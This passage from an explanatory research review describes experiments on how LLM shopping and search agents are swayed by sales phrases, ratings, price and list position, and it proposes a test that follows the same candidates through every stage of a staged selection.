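Among people who saw the same products, a higher rating raised the chance that a product was chosen by 5 points, and a sales phrase raised it by 10. Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased, but choosing the better-rated or cheaper of two similar products is sensible if the user has stated no other preference. The human comparison is also imprecise because it involved only 30 people. The agents' response to sales phrases is stronger evidence of a problem, especially when the phrases are vague and contain little information about quality.

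Instructions reduced the effect of these phrases more than the effect of position. Telling the agent that the user didn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the phrases' effect. But the agents tended to overreact to such statements, letting one preference override almost everything else.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured a phrase's influence by raising the price of the product that carried it until the model chose that product only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose a product with an added sentence, whether the sentence was neutral or claimed that over 10,000 customers had chosen a best-selling model, so how often a phrase wins at equal prices doesn't show how much influence it has. The neutral sentence offset a price increase of only 2%, compared with about 13% for the best-seller claim.

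The effect of position can also be expressed as a share of the price. For highly price-sensitive models, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so it mainly decided between options that were otherwise nearly equal. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two small models that largely ignored price. A search engine's order would therefore have a limited effect on a careful shopping agent but could almost determine the choice of a weak one.

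Most of the models in these shopping experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact effect sizes may not apply to current agents. But newer models aren't necessarily less biased in every respect. Song and colleagues tested several models from 2026, and found that within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger source preferences.

### Following the same candidates through every cut

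None of these experiments follows the same candidates through every stage and compares the result with a single choice from the full pool. Jiang and colleagues follow an agent over several searches, but the candidates change. Arat and Sefer keep the candidates fixed but rank them only once, and the shopping experiments start with the shortlist already on the page.

A complete test would need a fixed collection in which the best candidate is known. Researchers would record whether each run first lost that candidate in the search, the reranking, the notes or the final pick. They would also repeat the runs with the candidates in different orders, to separate consistent rejections from those that depend on a candidate's position.

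The same model would then choose once from the whole collection, for comparison. A staged search that drops the best candidate 20% of the time may still do better than a single choice from a very large pool, as the registry search suggests.
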